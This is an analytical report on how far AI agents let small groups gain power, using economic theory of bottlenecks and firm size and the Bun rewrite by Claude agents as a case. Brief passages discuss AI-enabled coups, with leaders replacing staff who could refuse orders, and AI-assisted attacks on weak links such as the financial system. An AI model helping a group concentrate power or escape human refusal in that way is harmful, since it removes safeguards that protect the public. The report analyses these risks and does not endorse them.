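# Bottlenecks AI leaves in place for small groups seeking power

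## Small groups, power, and what AI has made cheap

Large undertakings have usually needed large staffs, who spent much of their time on intellectual work such as drafting, calculating, planning and checking each other's figures. AI systems now do a growing share of this work, often for much less than a salary, so a few people can attempt things that used to take a department. It is less clear how much they can achieve, since a company or a government also needs money, buildings, permits and the cooperation of strangers.

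In May 2026, one engineer supervising many copies of Anthropic's model Claude translated a program of 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Developers use the program, Bun, to run and package JavaScript code, and download it more than 22 million times a month. Sumner, who created Bun and ran the project, estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year to do it by hand, and thinks that in practice nobody would have started.

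The work began with about three hours of conversation, which Claude turned into a written guide for the translation. A trial on three of the 1,448 files followed. Then up to 64 copies of Claude ran at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong. The first full draft did not run and produced about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through as a queue. The project was ready to merge when Bun's existing test suite, with more than a million checks, passed on all six platforms. The tests missed 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed.

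The Bun rewrite was a favorable case. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely says anyone repeating it would need a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will work. Sumner, the engineer, also works at Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025, and much of the rewrite used a version of Claude Fable 5 that the public could not yet get.

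Suppose the same engineer, with the same 64 agents, wanted to run a bank. The agents could write the ledger software and draft the lending policy. But somebody has to own the assets and sign the contracts, which requires legal personhood (the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued). The bank also needs a license, and people and procedures to comply with the rules that come with it. It needs enough money to absorb losses and pay damages, and depositors who believe they will get their money back.

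A port also needs deep water, a quay, cranes and land, and the owner must pay for nearly all of this before the first ship arrives. A province is harder still. Its population has to accept the engineer's orders as binding, which requires legitimacy. Legitimacy is the belief of others that an actor has the right to decide, so that they comply without force. Other governments, courts and banks also have to treat the new administration as the valid one, a status usually called recognition. Where legitimacy is lacking, the administration needs coercive capacity, meaning the people, equipment and institutions that can compel compliance. The power of numbers also constrains it, because a population that strikes, marches or refuses to pay taxes can stop most governments from governing.

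The limits to examine are capital and physical assets, legal standing and licenses, compliance and liability, trust, legitimacy, enforcement, and headcount. Better software eases some of these a little, but it seems unlikely to provide a physical asset such as a harbor.

### Groups, power and bottlenecks

Here, a small group means a handful to a few dozen people acting together, with AI doing most of their intellectual work. It might be a startup, a political movement or a faction inside a ministry.

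Power is the ability to get large-scale outcomes that depend on what other people do or allow. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* takes a similar definition from the sociologist Max Weber, in which an actor has power if it can secure the outcomes it favors, even when others resist. The definition used here puts more weight on permission, because small groups fail more often for lack of approval than because someone fights them. By either definition, the Bun translation involved rather little power, because hardly anyone outside the company had to act or consent, even though the project was large.

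A bottleneck is an input or permission whose shortage limits the result however much of everything else there is. Bottlenecks come in degrees when the input does. A group with half the money for a port can perhaps build a smaller port. A gate is a bottleneck of the yes-or-no kind, where partial possession is worth nothing: an applicant who has met nine of ten conditions for a banking license may not take nine-tenths of the deposits. The difference matters for AI, since cheap intellectual work can stretch a scarce input further, while at a gate it can only improve the application. (Economists have formal models of the first kind of limit, and those come next.)

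The same limit also affects some groups much more than others. An outsider group must build or obtain every resource itself. An insider group already controls a large organization or a state office, along with its license, buildings, bank account and usually people who are used to obeying it. Sumner does not control Anthropic, but the project could use much of what an insider has: an established product, its users' trust, a test suite built up over years, and early access to the model. Two strangers with the same skill and the same Claude subscription would have started with far less.

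Insiders also face a bottleneck, because they depend on other insiders. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have needed a ruling coalition of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, and that company leaders have similarly depended on boards and senior executives. If AI systems can carry out a leader's instructions directly, the leader depends less on these people. This is the worry behind the literature on AI-enabled coups. AI may therefore let insiders replace staff who could have refused their orders, whereas outsiders would mostly use it to do the work of staff they could never have hired.

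### What is cheap in December 2026, and for whom

The usual measure of AI agents' ability is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures or estimates how long each of a set of tasks would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon on software tasks at about 12 hours, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the exact number deserves little weight.

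METR has since extended the measurement to longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Day-long software tasks are therefore well within these models' abilities.

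AI models are less capable at work that nobody can check automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the regular work of their own research institute, Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded it as they would a colleague's. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newest leaders, and none met the standard for an employee.

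The agents could use Bun's million checks to find out whether each change had worked, with almost no human attention. A negotiation with a port authority has no such tests, so the few people in a small group must judge the result themselves.

The makers of the best public models sell access to anyone they are willing to serve. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own or rented machines, lag behind them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by taking an open model's score on a common index and counting the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better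 open model; Kimi's was 64 days when its weights were released.

The gap is somewhat wider on other measures. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. An analysis from earlier in the year, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. This suggests that public scores overstate how well open models perform, since developers can train towards a test they can see. All these figures compare open models with the models companies sell. As Raschka notes, the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

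Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months and that the closed models' time horizon doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. That gap is a real handicap in a race between two software firms, but it seems minor for a group that depends on open models and is held back by the lack of a license.

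Open weights do have one advantage that benchmarks don't measure, which is that a government order cannot recall copies already on someone's own servers. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company responded by switching them off worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). Access began to return on July 1, after the Commerce Department withdrew the controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). For those weeks, access to the models depended on the government. Gergely recalls that even Sumner, who was inside Anthropic, was reluctant to talk about the Bun project while the tool behind it was unavailable.

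Large projects done by AI agents still cost a substantial amount of money. The Bun translation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, which Gergely compares to a year's base salary for one engineer at a mid-tier American company. Prices have since come down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives Fable 5.2's prices as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a fragment of a word. At those rates, the 690 million tokens that the agents wrote for Bun would cost $27,600 and the 5.9 billion fresh tokens that they read would cost $47,200, before counting another 72 billion tokens of stored context that they reread. Reading would cost more than writing, which matters to any group that wants agents to digest a regulatory code. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, observe that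 many tasks already cannot justify Fable 5.2's price. A funded startup can easily afford to run dozens of agents for two weeks, but a tenants' association probably can't.

### Two expectations

Some people expect these changes to free small groups from depending on large organizations. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, begins by noting that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. Leaders must pay each of those people and, to some degree, persuade them that the work is at least acceptable. With AI workforces, a few people could carry out projects on that scale without doing either. This is the hope behind the one-person company, but it also raises the worry that a safeguard would disappear, since leaders would no longer have to persuade anyone that the work is acceptable.

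The opposing view is that AI enriches whoever already owns what it cannot supply. If everyone can hire the same agents, the agents give nobody an edge, and the advantage goes to people who have a port, a license or a police force. 80,000 Hours expects less money to go to workers by default and more to owners of capital. Stead and Hobbs add that control of AI's own inputs is concentrated, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlling over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. They also describe a developer that makes its systems widely available and still captures almost all of the economic benefit.

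These two expectations conflict less than they seem to, and 80,000 Hours holds a version of both. A faction that already runs a ministry or a large company benefits both from needing fewer people and from owning what others lack. The expectations differ mainly about outsiders, whose prospects seem to depend on whether the holders of scarce things will sell or rent them to a newcomer on ordinary terms. A warehouse owner generally will, but a central bank will not sell a license to the highest bidder, and an army is not supposed to be for hire. If most of what a group needs can be bought or rented as easily as a warehouse, the first expectation is more likely to hold.

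A second key question is whether models close to the best will stay on general sale. At the end of 2026 they mostly are, though open-weight models lag slightly and access was interrupted once for some weeks. 80,000 Hours accepts that continued competition could keep these models on sale and reduce differences between people. It also accepts that electorates, civil society and the press will defend the power they have if they can tell what is going on. But it warns that companies already use some models without releasing them, and that far fewer people could have access to the very best ones in future.

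### What the evidence can settle

No single kind of evidence covers banks, ports and provinces. Economic theory can show why firms exist and which input limits the result under given assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold for any real industry. Field experiments are better at showing cause and effect because researchers choose at random which businesses get AI, but the businesses tend to be small and the trials short. Business and investment records cover larger sums and longer periods, but failed companies leave fewer records than successful ones.

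Statutes and court cases establish what a group may do today, which is often all one needs to know about a gate, but they don't cover what legislators will do next year. Cost studies estimate the cost of compliance, and the estimates depend a good deal on who makes them. Experiments on trust can isolate what makes a stranger believe a message, though usually with little money at stake.

The evidence on legitimacy and force is mostly historical. Case histories show how new authorities gained recognition or failed to, but historians write up the memorable cases. Datasets of coups, strikes and protests also include the forgettable ones, so they give a rough base rate. Nearly all of this evidence comes from a world in which soldiers, clerks and tax collectors were people who could refuse. It is therefore good evidence about a group that uses AI for planning and humans for everything else, but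 much weaker evidence about a state that has automated its police.

Some bottlenecks are durable, meaning they would remain even if AI and robots kept improving. Others are transitional and disappear with further technical progress or wider deployment. Past data gives some indication of which is which, but the distinction is about the future, so drawing it relies heavily on forecasts and technical trends. These are the weakest kind of evidence because a prediction about robot dockworkers, for example, can't be checked until such robots exist.

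## Economic theory: what limits output when thinking is nearly free

Take a project with two inputs. One is cognition, C, meaning the planning, drafting and analysis that AI can do. The other, K, is something AI can't supply, such as a quay. Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function, which with equal weights is

output = (0.5 × C^r + 0.5 × K^r)^(1/r), where r = (e − 1)/e.

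The elasticity of substitution, e, measures how easily one input can replace another. When e is below one, the scarcer input caps output.

With an elasticity of one half, r is −1 and the formula simplifies to 2/(1/C + 1/K). One unit of each input gives an output of 1. If AI raises C to 10 while K stays at 1, output rises to only 1.82, and even unlimited C would raise it only to 2. With an elasticity of two, the formula becomes (0.5√C + 0.5√K)². Ten units of C then give 4.33, and output has no ceiling, so enough planning would make up for a missing quay. This is hard to believe of a port but easier to believe of an election campaign, which might well replace some paid advertising with better-written messages.

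The case for bottlenecks therefore rests on the elasticity, and it matters how far below one the number is.

| Elasticity | Output with C = 10, K = 1 | Output with C = 100, K = 1 | Output with unlimited C, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 7.47 | 512 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | no ceiling |

At 0.9 a ceiling exists, but it is 512 times the starting output, and few groups would ever get near it.

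### Time and permission

The same reasoning applies to time. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, 80 of them intellectual work. If AI does that part ten times faster, the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 weeks. If AI does it instantly, the other 20 weeks remain, so the project can be at most five times faster. (This is again the formula for an elasticity of one half, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2.) The Bun rewrite took 11 days where Sumner expected a year, so work that AI couldn't speed up can have made up at most about 3% of that year. Few projects outside software are likely to have a share that small.

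The fivefold limit holds only if the remaining 20 weeks do not change. That time could shrink if better paperwork leads to fewer questions from the permit office, or grow if AI lets other applicants file more.

A gate is a harsher limit, because without the permission output is zero, however large C and K are. In the formula, it multiplies output by 1 with the permission and by 0 without it. If a better application raises the chance of approval from 30% to 40%, expected output rises by a third. The risk compounds across gates, so a project that needs five independent approvals, each 90% likely, gets all five only 59% of the time.

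### O-rings and weak links

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production using this kind of multiplication. The name comes from the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a machine with thousands of components. Each task has a quality between 0 and 1, which is the average share of the product's value that survives the task. Output is proportional to all the qualities multiplied together.

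If ten tasks are each done at 0.9 quality and their qualities multiply, the product keeps about 35% of its full value. If AI then does nine of the tasks perfectly, the product keeps 90%. Perfecting the tenth task would have added about 4 percentage points at the start but now adds 10, so whoever does that task matters more than twice as much to the result, even though their work hasn't changed.

Kremer assumes that a firm cannot replace quality with quantity. Two mediocre chefs, for example, cannot replace a good one. AI agents weaken this assumption for some tasks, such as the Bun rewrite, where extra copies of Claude improved the result. The assumption still holds for tasks that a group can't repeat, such as negotiating with a port authority, because it can't make 64 attempts and keep the best one.

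The model also predicts that firms that do most tasks well will bid the most for good people, because they gain the most from doing the remaining task well. A small group with excellent AI should want an excellent harbor engineer, but every large company with the same AI will want one too.

Kremer's evidence is a set of patterns that fit the model. For example, secretaries earn more at investment banks than at retail banks, and productivity differs enormously between rich and poor countries. Kremer grants that each pattern may have other causes. Together the patterns make the model plausible, but they do not measure how strongly tasks depend on each other.

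*Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (Jones, 2010) uses the constant-elasticity formula to let the strength of this dependence vary. As the elasticity falls towards zero, output approaches the smallest of the inputs. In Jones's example, instructions for making socks are of little use to a factory owner who can't import knitting machines, get reliable electricity or meet the legal requirements. AI has made the instructions nearly free, but the owner still needs the other inputs. However, Jones treats an elasticity below one as a plausible assumption, and concedes that the effects of complementarity are often smaller than expected because producers find substitutes.

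### How strong the dependence is

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the weak-links idea to the whole American economy. They assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, and two kinds of evidence support this assumption. The first is estimates of how easily capital replaces labor, including a meta-analysis with a mean of 0.3 and newer papers with values between 0.4 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower than these estimates, because they also reflect firms moving tasks from workers to machines. The second is the share of income that goes to computers, which peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, their share would have risen.

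This is reasonable evidence that the economy as a whole has an elasticity below one, but weaker evidence about a particular group, because nobody has estimated how well AI planning replaces things like a good reputation or a warehouse. The historical estimates also mostly describe machines that could not plan.

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, infinite productivity in software, which is about 2% of American GDP, would raise GDP by less than 2%. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of GDP, would raise it by about 18%. The same change would raise GDP by 50% at an elasticity of 0.5 and more than triple it at 0.75. Even at 0.3, infinite productivity in 95% of tasks would multiply output by about 3.6, so a low elasticity still allows a large gain once few tasks remain unautomated.

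An economy has to perform all of its own tasks, whereas a small group can pay other people to do many of its tasks. The 18% figure is therefore a poor forecast for a startup, though it fits better for the tasks the startup cannot pay others to do.

In the theoretical model of *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), a worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, by Gans, gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and can take more care over strategy. Similarly, five people with AI could spend most of their week dealing with regulators and investors. The extra time helps if that work was getting too little attention, but it can't produce ten years of accounts for an investor who wants to see them.

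Weak links also make disruption easier. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that damage to a single link can do great harm, for example if someone uses AI to hack the financial system. A bank needs every link to hold in order to run, so a group can stop it by breaking just one. Small groups may therefore be able to disrupt institutions well before they can run them.

### Who gains when thinking gets cheap

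The two-input example also shows how income is divided. In a competitive market, each unit of an input earns what one more unit would add to output. At the start, with one unit of each input, the owner of the quay and the suppliers of cognition each earn 0.5. With an elasticity of one half and C at 10, the owner earns 1.65 of the total output of 1.82, or 91%. The suppliers of cognition deliver ten times as much as before but together earn a third as much. With an elasticity of two, the owner's share falls to 24%, but total output is larger, so the owner still earns about twice as much as at the start.

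Real owners can also bargain, and may get more than a competitive market would give them. Teece made this argument about inventions in 1986. A revised version of that paper, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, describes the case of EMI, a British electronics and music company that brought the CAT scanner to the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing to use such a sophisticated machine, and EMI was slow to realize how much this mattered. General Electric and Technicare already had those services and a reputation among hospitals, and they could copy the scanner's essential features. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead. In 1979 its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the failure of the scanner business drove EMI into a takeover.

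In Teece's explanation, who profits from an invention depends on how easily rivals can copy the idea and whether the complementary assets, the things an inventor needs to sell the invention, are generic or specialized. A generic asset, such as a factory for running shoes, serves many products and has many owners, so the inventor can get access to one through an ordinary contract. A specialized asset has to fit the invention, and few people will build one for a stranger. When the idea is easy to copy and the asset is specialized, the asset's owner can demand most of the profit or copy the idea. An owner with a complete monopoly over the asset could conceivably take all the profit.

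A small group whose advantage consists of code and plans is in a weak position, because a rival with the same agents can probably reproduce them in weeks. EMI at least had patents, and kept collecting royalties after it lost the market. Teece adds that a company can rarely lock up an asset completely without the government's cooperation. Licenses are therefore the most worrying case for an outsider, because a license is a form of that cooperation.

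Contracts sometimes favor the newcomer, though. Microsoft was far smaller than IBM when it agreed to supply the operating system for IBM's personal computer, and the deal brought it sales and instant credibility. Teece picked these cases to illustrate a mechanism, so we can't use them to estimate how often the inventor loses.

### Working around the bottleneck

The main objection to this is that people reorganize. A firm that can't get enough of one input changes its product, methods or suppliers until it needs less of it, so the elasticity should be higher over ten years than over one. Jones and Tonetti accept a version of this, since in their model capital replaces labor more easily once firms can change which tasks they automate.

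The simplest adjustment is to spend the savings on the scarce input. Suppose a group has a budget of 2 and pays 1 for each unit of cognition (C) and of the scarce input (K). If cognition becomes free, the group can buy two units of K, and with the elasticity still at one half, its output rises to 4 rather than 2. But someone must be willing to sell K, and its price will rise if every other group spends the same savings on it.

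Firms can also rearrange the work. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps, all essential. A person has to check any AI step that stands alone, but when AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last one. A data scientist might let AI find the data, run the analysis and draft the report, then check only the report. A human step between AI steps adds another check, so a firm can gain by giving that step to AI even when a person would do it better.

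To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined records of which tasks people give to Claude with the order of steps in documented business processes. Steps done by AI cluster together, and AI is more likely to do a similar step in a workflow where it also does the neighboring steps. AI does fewer of the steps suited to it when those steps are scattered. These are correlations from an early stage of adoption, but they suggest that a port project would gain less from AI than a software project with the same amount of paperwork, because surveys, inspections and signatures interrupt the port's paperwork. Reorganizing the port project would reduce the labor between inspections but would not remove the inspections.

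Early results may also understate the eventual gain. In the model in *Workflows and Automation*, automating the first few tasks in a closely related cluster adds little or nothing, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more.

In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth, the tasks that AI can't do hold growth back more when workers are slow to switch to them. A group of five can switch tasks within days, but it still has only five people's labor. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a growth model by Davidson and colleagues in which output can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

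The elasticity may not rise at all. *AI and Scale* (2026) calculates the elasticity between labor and AI in a model of computer vision, and projects that it will fall from above one to below one as automation spreads, perhaps because firms automate the easy tasks first and are left with the hard ones. Large firms also have an advantage in the model because they can spread the fixed cost of training a system over more output, though a group that rents a general-purpose AI model avoids much of that cost.

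The objection seems right about inputs that a group can buy or design around. A shipper with no quay can use someone else's port, and robots may eventually replace some dockworkers. The objection is much weaker for a gate such as a banking license, because even a good plan can't substitute for the license until the law changes. A group without a license can still work through a bank that has one, but it has to find a willing bank, agree on terms and hold the bank to them, and the bank can end the arrangement.

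## Economic theory: why large organizations exist and whether AI shrinks them

Making a deal with a partner bank and holding the bank to it takes effort, which economists call a transaction cost. A small group can rent much of what a large organization owns if transaction costs are low. When they are high, the group has to own things and employ people itself, so it probably won't stay small.

Economists usually approach this question by asking why people form firms at all when they could buy each other's work on the market. The four main answers matter here because intellectual labor is only part of what firms do, and AI makes only that part cheap.

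### What firms do that markets don't

Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because using a market costs something. A buyer has to learn prices, negotiate, write a contract and check the work, while an employer can skip much of this by telling an employee what to do. A firm therefore grows until organizing one more task inside it costs as much as buying that task from outside.

Most transaction costs come from intellectual labor. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues say these costs are often the cost of human labor, and think AI agents could do the same tasks very cheaply. The exception is making an unwilling partner pay, which can require a court. But supervision inside a firm is also intellectual labor, so AI lowers both of the costs Coase compared. Suppose using an outside supplier adds $30 in transaction costs to a job, while doing it in-house adds $20 in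 supervision. The firm does the job itself. If AI cuts both costs by 80%, they fall to $6 and $4, and the firm still does the job itself. If AI cuts transaction costs by 80% but supervision by only half, they fall to $6 and $10, and the firm uses the supplier instead.

Oliver Williamson added the problem of assets that are worth much less outside one business relationship. Say a group spends $10 million on a crane built for one terminal, and the crane would be worth $3 million anywhere else. Once the crane is installed, the terminal's owner can cut the group's payments until they are worth only slightly more than $3 million, and the group still does better by staying. A group that expects this problem, which economists call hold-up, either won't buy the crane or will want to own the terminal too. AI can help write a tighter contract beforehand, but better planning does little to improve the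 group's bargaining position after the crane is in place. Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, see the same problem in a company's core records system, which costs so much to replace that the work around it tends to stay in-house.

Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore started from the fact that no contract covers every situation. The owner of an asset decides what happens to it in the situations left out, so ownership affects who has a reason to make an effort. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives the example of a café manager who learns what the neighborhood likes to eat. A manager who owns the café and its ovens can still use that knowledge if talks with the franchise company fail, and so has more reason to acquire it than a manager who owns nothing. Ownership is a legal right, not a form of labor, so an AI's advice about the ovens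 doesn't help a manager if the owner sells them.

David Kreps described the firm as the bearer of a reputation. The firm's name outlasts its employees, and treating customers unfairly would lose it future business, so customers can expect fair treatment even in situations that no contract covers. AI can help a firm do good work, but it can't supply years of past dealings. Five people can build a reputation if they last long enough, while an insider group already has one, whether good or bad.

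AI therefore directly affects Coase's reason for firms to exist, but affects the other reasons only slightly. How much a firm could shrink depends on how much of its size comes from Coase's reason, and that share surely differs between a software company and a port.

### The argument for smaller firms

The "Coasean singularity" is the idea that AI agents could make markets so easy to use that the boundaries of firms shift substantially. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent can ask many suppliers for quotes at once and keep negotiations open far longer than a person would. It could start bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027. Such an agent would give a group of five nearly the capacity of a purchasing department.

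They expect large shifts in what firms make and what they buy, but do not predict that firms will get smaller. They also describe ways in which making contact easier can backfire. If every job applicant sends a customized letter written by AI, employers face more applications and find it harder to pick the right person. Online platforms may respond by charging for each post, demanding proof of identity, or shutting out agents other than their own. These defenses probably hurt newcomers most, because newcomers rely mostly on letters and lack an established company's track record.

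Klein and Wieczorek predict smaller firms under certain conditions. In their "headless firm", a thin coordinating layer takes a customer's request and passes the work to many small suppliers, each running specialized AI agents. Whether this is cheaper than one large company depends on the costs of connecting the suppliers and checking their work. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business, so they have an interest in the outcome.

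A common technical standard makes it much cheaper to connect suppliers. If 20 suppliers each need a separate link to every other, that takes 190 links, and a 21st supplier adds 20 more. With a shared standard, each supplier connects once, so the 21st adds only one link.

Checking is harder. For a job that involves k suppliers, Klein and Wieczorek write the cost as

b × k^g + d × q × k².

The first term covers checks that someone can write once and reuse, and Klein and Wieczorek's argument holds only if g is below one. The second covers cases where the suppliers' results have to agree with each other, and q is the share of suppliers this applies to. With g at 0.5 and q constant, going from 4 suppliers to 16 doubles the first term and multiplies the second by 16. A market of small firms therefore works when the pieces of a job rarely have to match, as in research and content production. Klein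 and Wieczorek accept that their model fails for core ledgers and payment settlement, where the pieces often have to match, so it doesn't apply to the central business of a bank.

They also argue that fast-changing knowledge favors small specialists. A large company that does everything itself has to keep every department up to date, while an outside specialist can spread that cost over many clients. Their prediction applies to fields where knowledge changes quickly, records are easy to move and a common standard is achievable. They expect compliance to keep firms above some minimum size in finance and healthcare, and capital requirements to do the same in manufacturing and infrastructure. The evidence so far is anecdotal, such as developers connecting a new tool quickly through a common protocol. It seems reasonable to test the argument fairly soon against the experience of software businesses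 and political consultancies, but it offers little to a group that wants infrastructure such as a port.

### The argument for central ownership

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use the theory of Grossman, Hart and Moore to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They begin with Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner can run an economy, because the necessary knowledge is local and much of it is hard to put into words. In their model, as long as a café manager can't pass their knowledge on to headquarters, the manager should own the café, because it is worth nothing to headquarters without that knowledge. AI can turn much of that knowledge into data that headquarters can copy. Headquarters is then limited by how much data it can process.

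Suppose there are N managers with one asset each, and headquarters can handle K of those assets. Two more numbers describe the business. The first, λ, is how much more a manager's extra effort yields when headquarters directs the assets together, so a λ of 1.5 means 50% more. The second, α, is how much of the value of that effort a manager could realize without headquarters. Central ownership produces more in total if

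λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

The formula compares the managers' total incentives under the two arrangements. In the bargaining over profits, what a manager can produce together with headquarters gets a weight of (N − 1)/(2(N + 1)), and what the manager can produce alone gets a weight of one half. With ten managers, the first weight is about 0.41. If the managers own their assets and α is 0.2, their incentives add up to 10 × (0.41 + 0.1), or 5.1. If headquarters owns everything but can handle only five assets, they add up to 5 × 0.41 × λ. Central ownership gives the larger total once λ exceeds about 2.49.

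If AI doubles headquarters' capacity so that it covers all ten assets, the threshold halves to about 1.24. A business in which coordination adds 50% easily clears this new threshold but falls well short of the old one. More independent managers raise the threshold again, to about 1.98 when α is 0.8 and all ten assets are within headquarters' capacity.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership can still be better below the threshold, because it also gives headquarters more reason to make an effort. The model makes the strong assumption that λ is the same whether headquarters joins two assets or ten.

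Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early support for their argument in retailing. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its stores when to mix dough, which varieties to emphasize and when to hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have over 40% today. Most of that growth happened before capable AI existed, and private equity firms buying up small chains also contributed. The retail history is decent evidence that computers can move decisions to headquarters, but weaker evidence about what AI will do.

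Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that companies that invest heavily in information technology have grown more in sales than in headcount. Central ownership therefore doesn't require a large staff. The headquarters in the model could be five people with a lot of computing power, as long as they own the cafés. Five outsiders would have to buy the cafés first, while people who already run the chain would only have to stop delegating.

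Three forces could still keep decisions dispersed. First, AI may remain worse than people at some things, such as reading a customer's face or handling rare cases with little data. Second, even if AI made every decision, messages take time and connections fail, so a drone or a trading program may have to decide on the spot, and contracts between machines would still have gaps. Third, people may insist on human or local control through competition law, professional licensing or a simple preference for a human judge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy. This is plausible for the technical exceptions, but better AI would not by itself remove legal ones such as licensing requirements.

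### Why firms might shrink and then grow

The two predictions can both be right at different times. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, separate two abilities that people usually lump together. Competence is skill at tasks such as coding or writing. Coordination is the ability to work with others without losing information or pulling in different directions. In their main example, a firm with m members, human or AI, has

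output per member = competence × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1),

where y is the members' average coordination. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. When y is below 1, the last factor is the loss from having more colleagues to coordinate with. Output per member peaks at a best size of

1.75/(1 − y) − 1.

Doubling competence doubles what each member produces but does not change the best size, because competence does not appear in this second formula. Better coordination changes the best size a great deal, as these figures for a firm with a competence of 5 show.

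| Coordination (y) | Best size | Output per member at best size | Output per member in a firm of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 0.9 | 16.5 | 19.6 | 18.4 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 27.1 | 22.0 |
| 1.1 | no limit | no limit | 27.2 |

Over much of this range, a small firm loses little output per member. At a coordination of 0.9, a firm of six produces 94% as much per member as a firm of the best size. Once coordination reaches 1, a larger firm always produces more per member, so there is no best size. At 1.1, a firm of six produces 27 per member, a firm of a thousand about 57, and a firm of a million about 115.

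Firms may shrink at first because AI's competence has improved before its coordination. Skilled AI copies are attractive to a firm even if they work together badly, but average coordination falls as they replace people. If copies with a coordination of 0.6 replaced half the members of a firm that averaged 0.78, the average would drop to 0.69 and the best size from about 7 to about 4.6. If AI coordination later rises past the human level, replacing people raises the average, and a larger firm then has more use for good coordinators, which favors still more AI. Once coordination passes 1, one giant firm can supply almost an entire large market more cheaply than several smaller ones. Imas and colleagues add that firms could then shrink again, because fewer copies of increasingly capable AI can produce all that customers will buy.

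AI might cross this threshold even though people never have. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that people can share only part of what they know, and that most would rather not work. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers may be able to train them not to shirk. The usual limits on the size of firms may therefore come from the limits of human staff.

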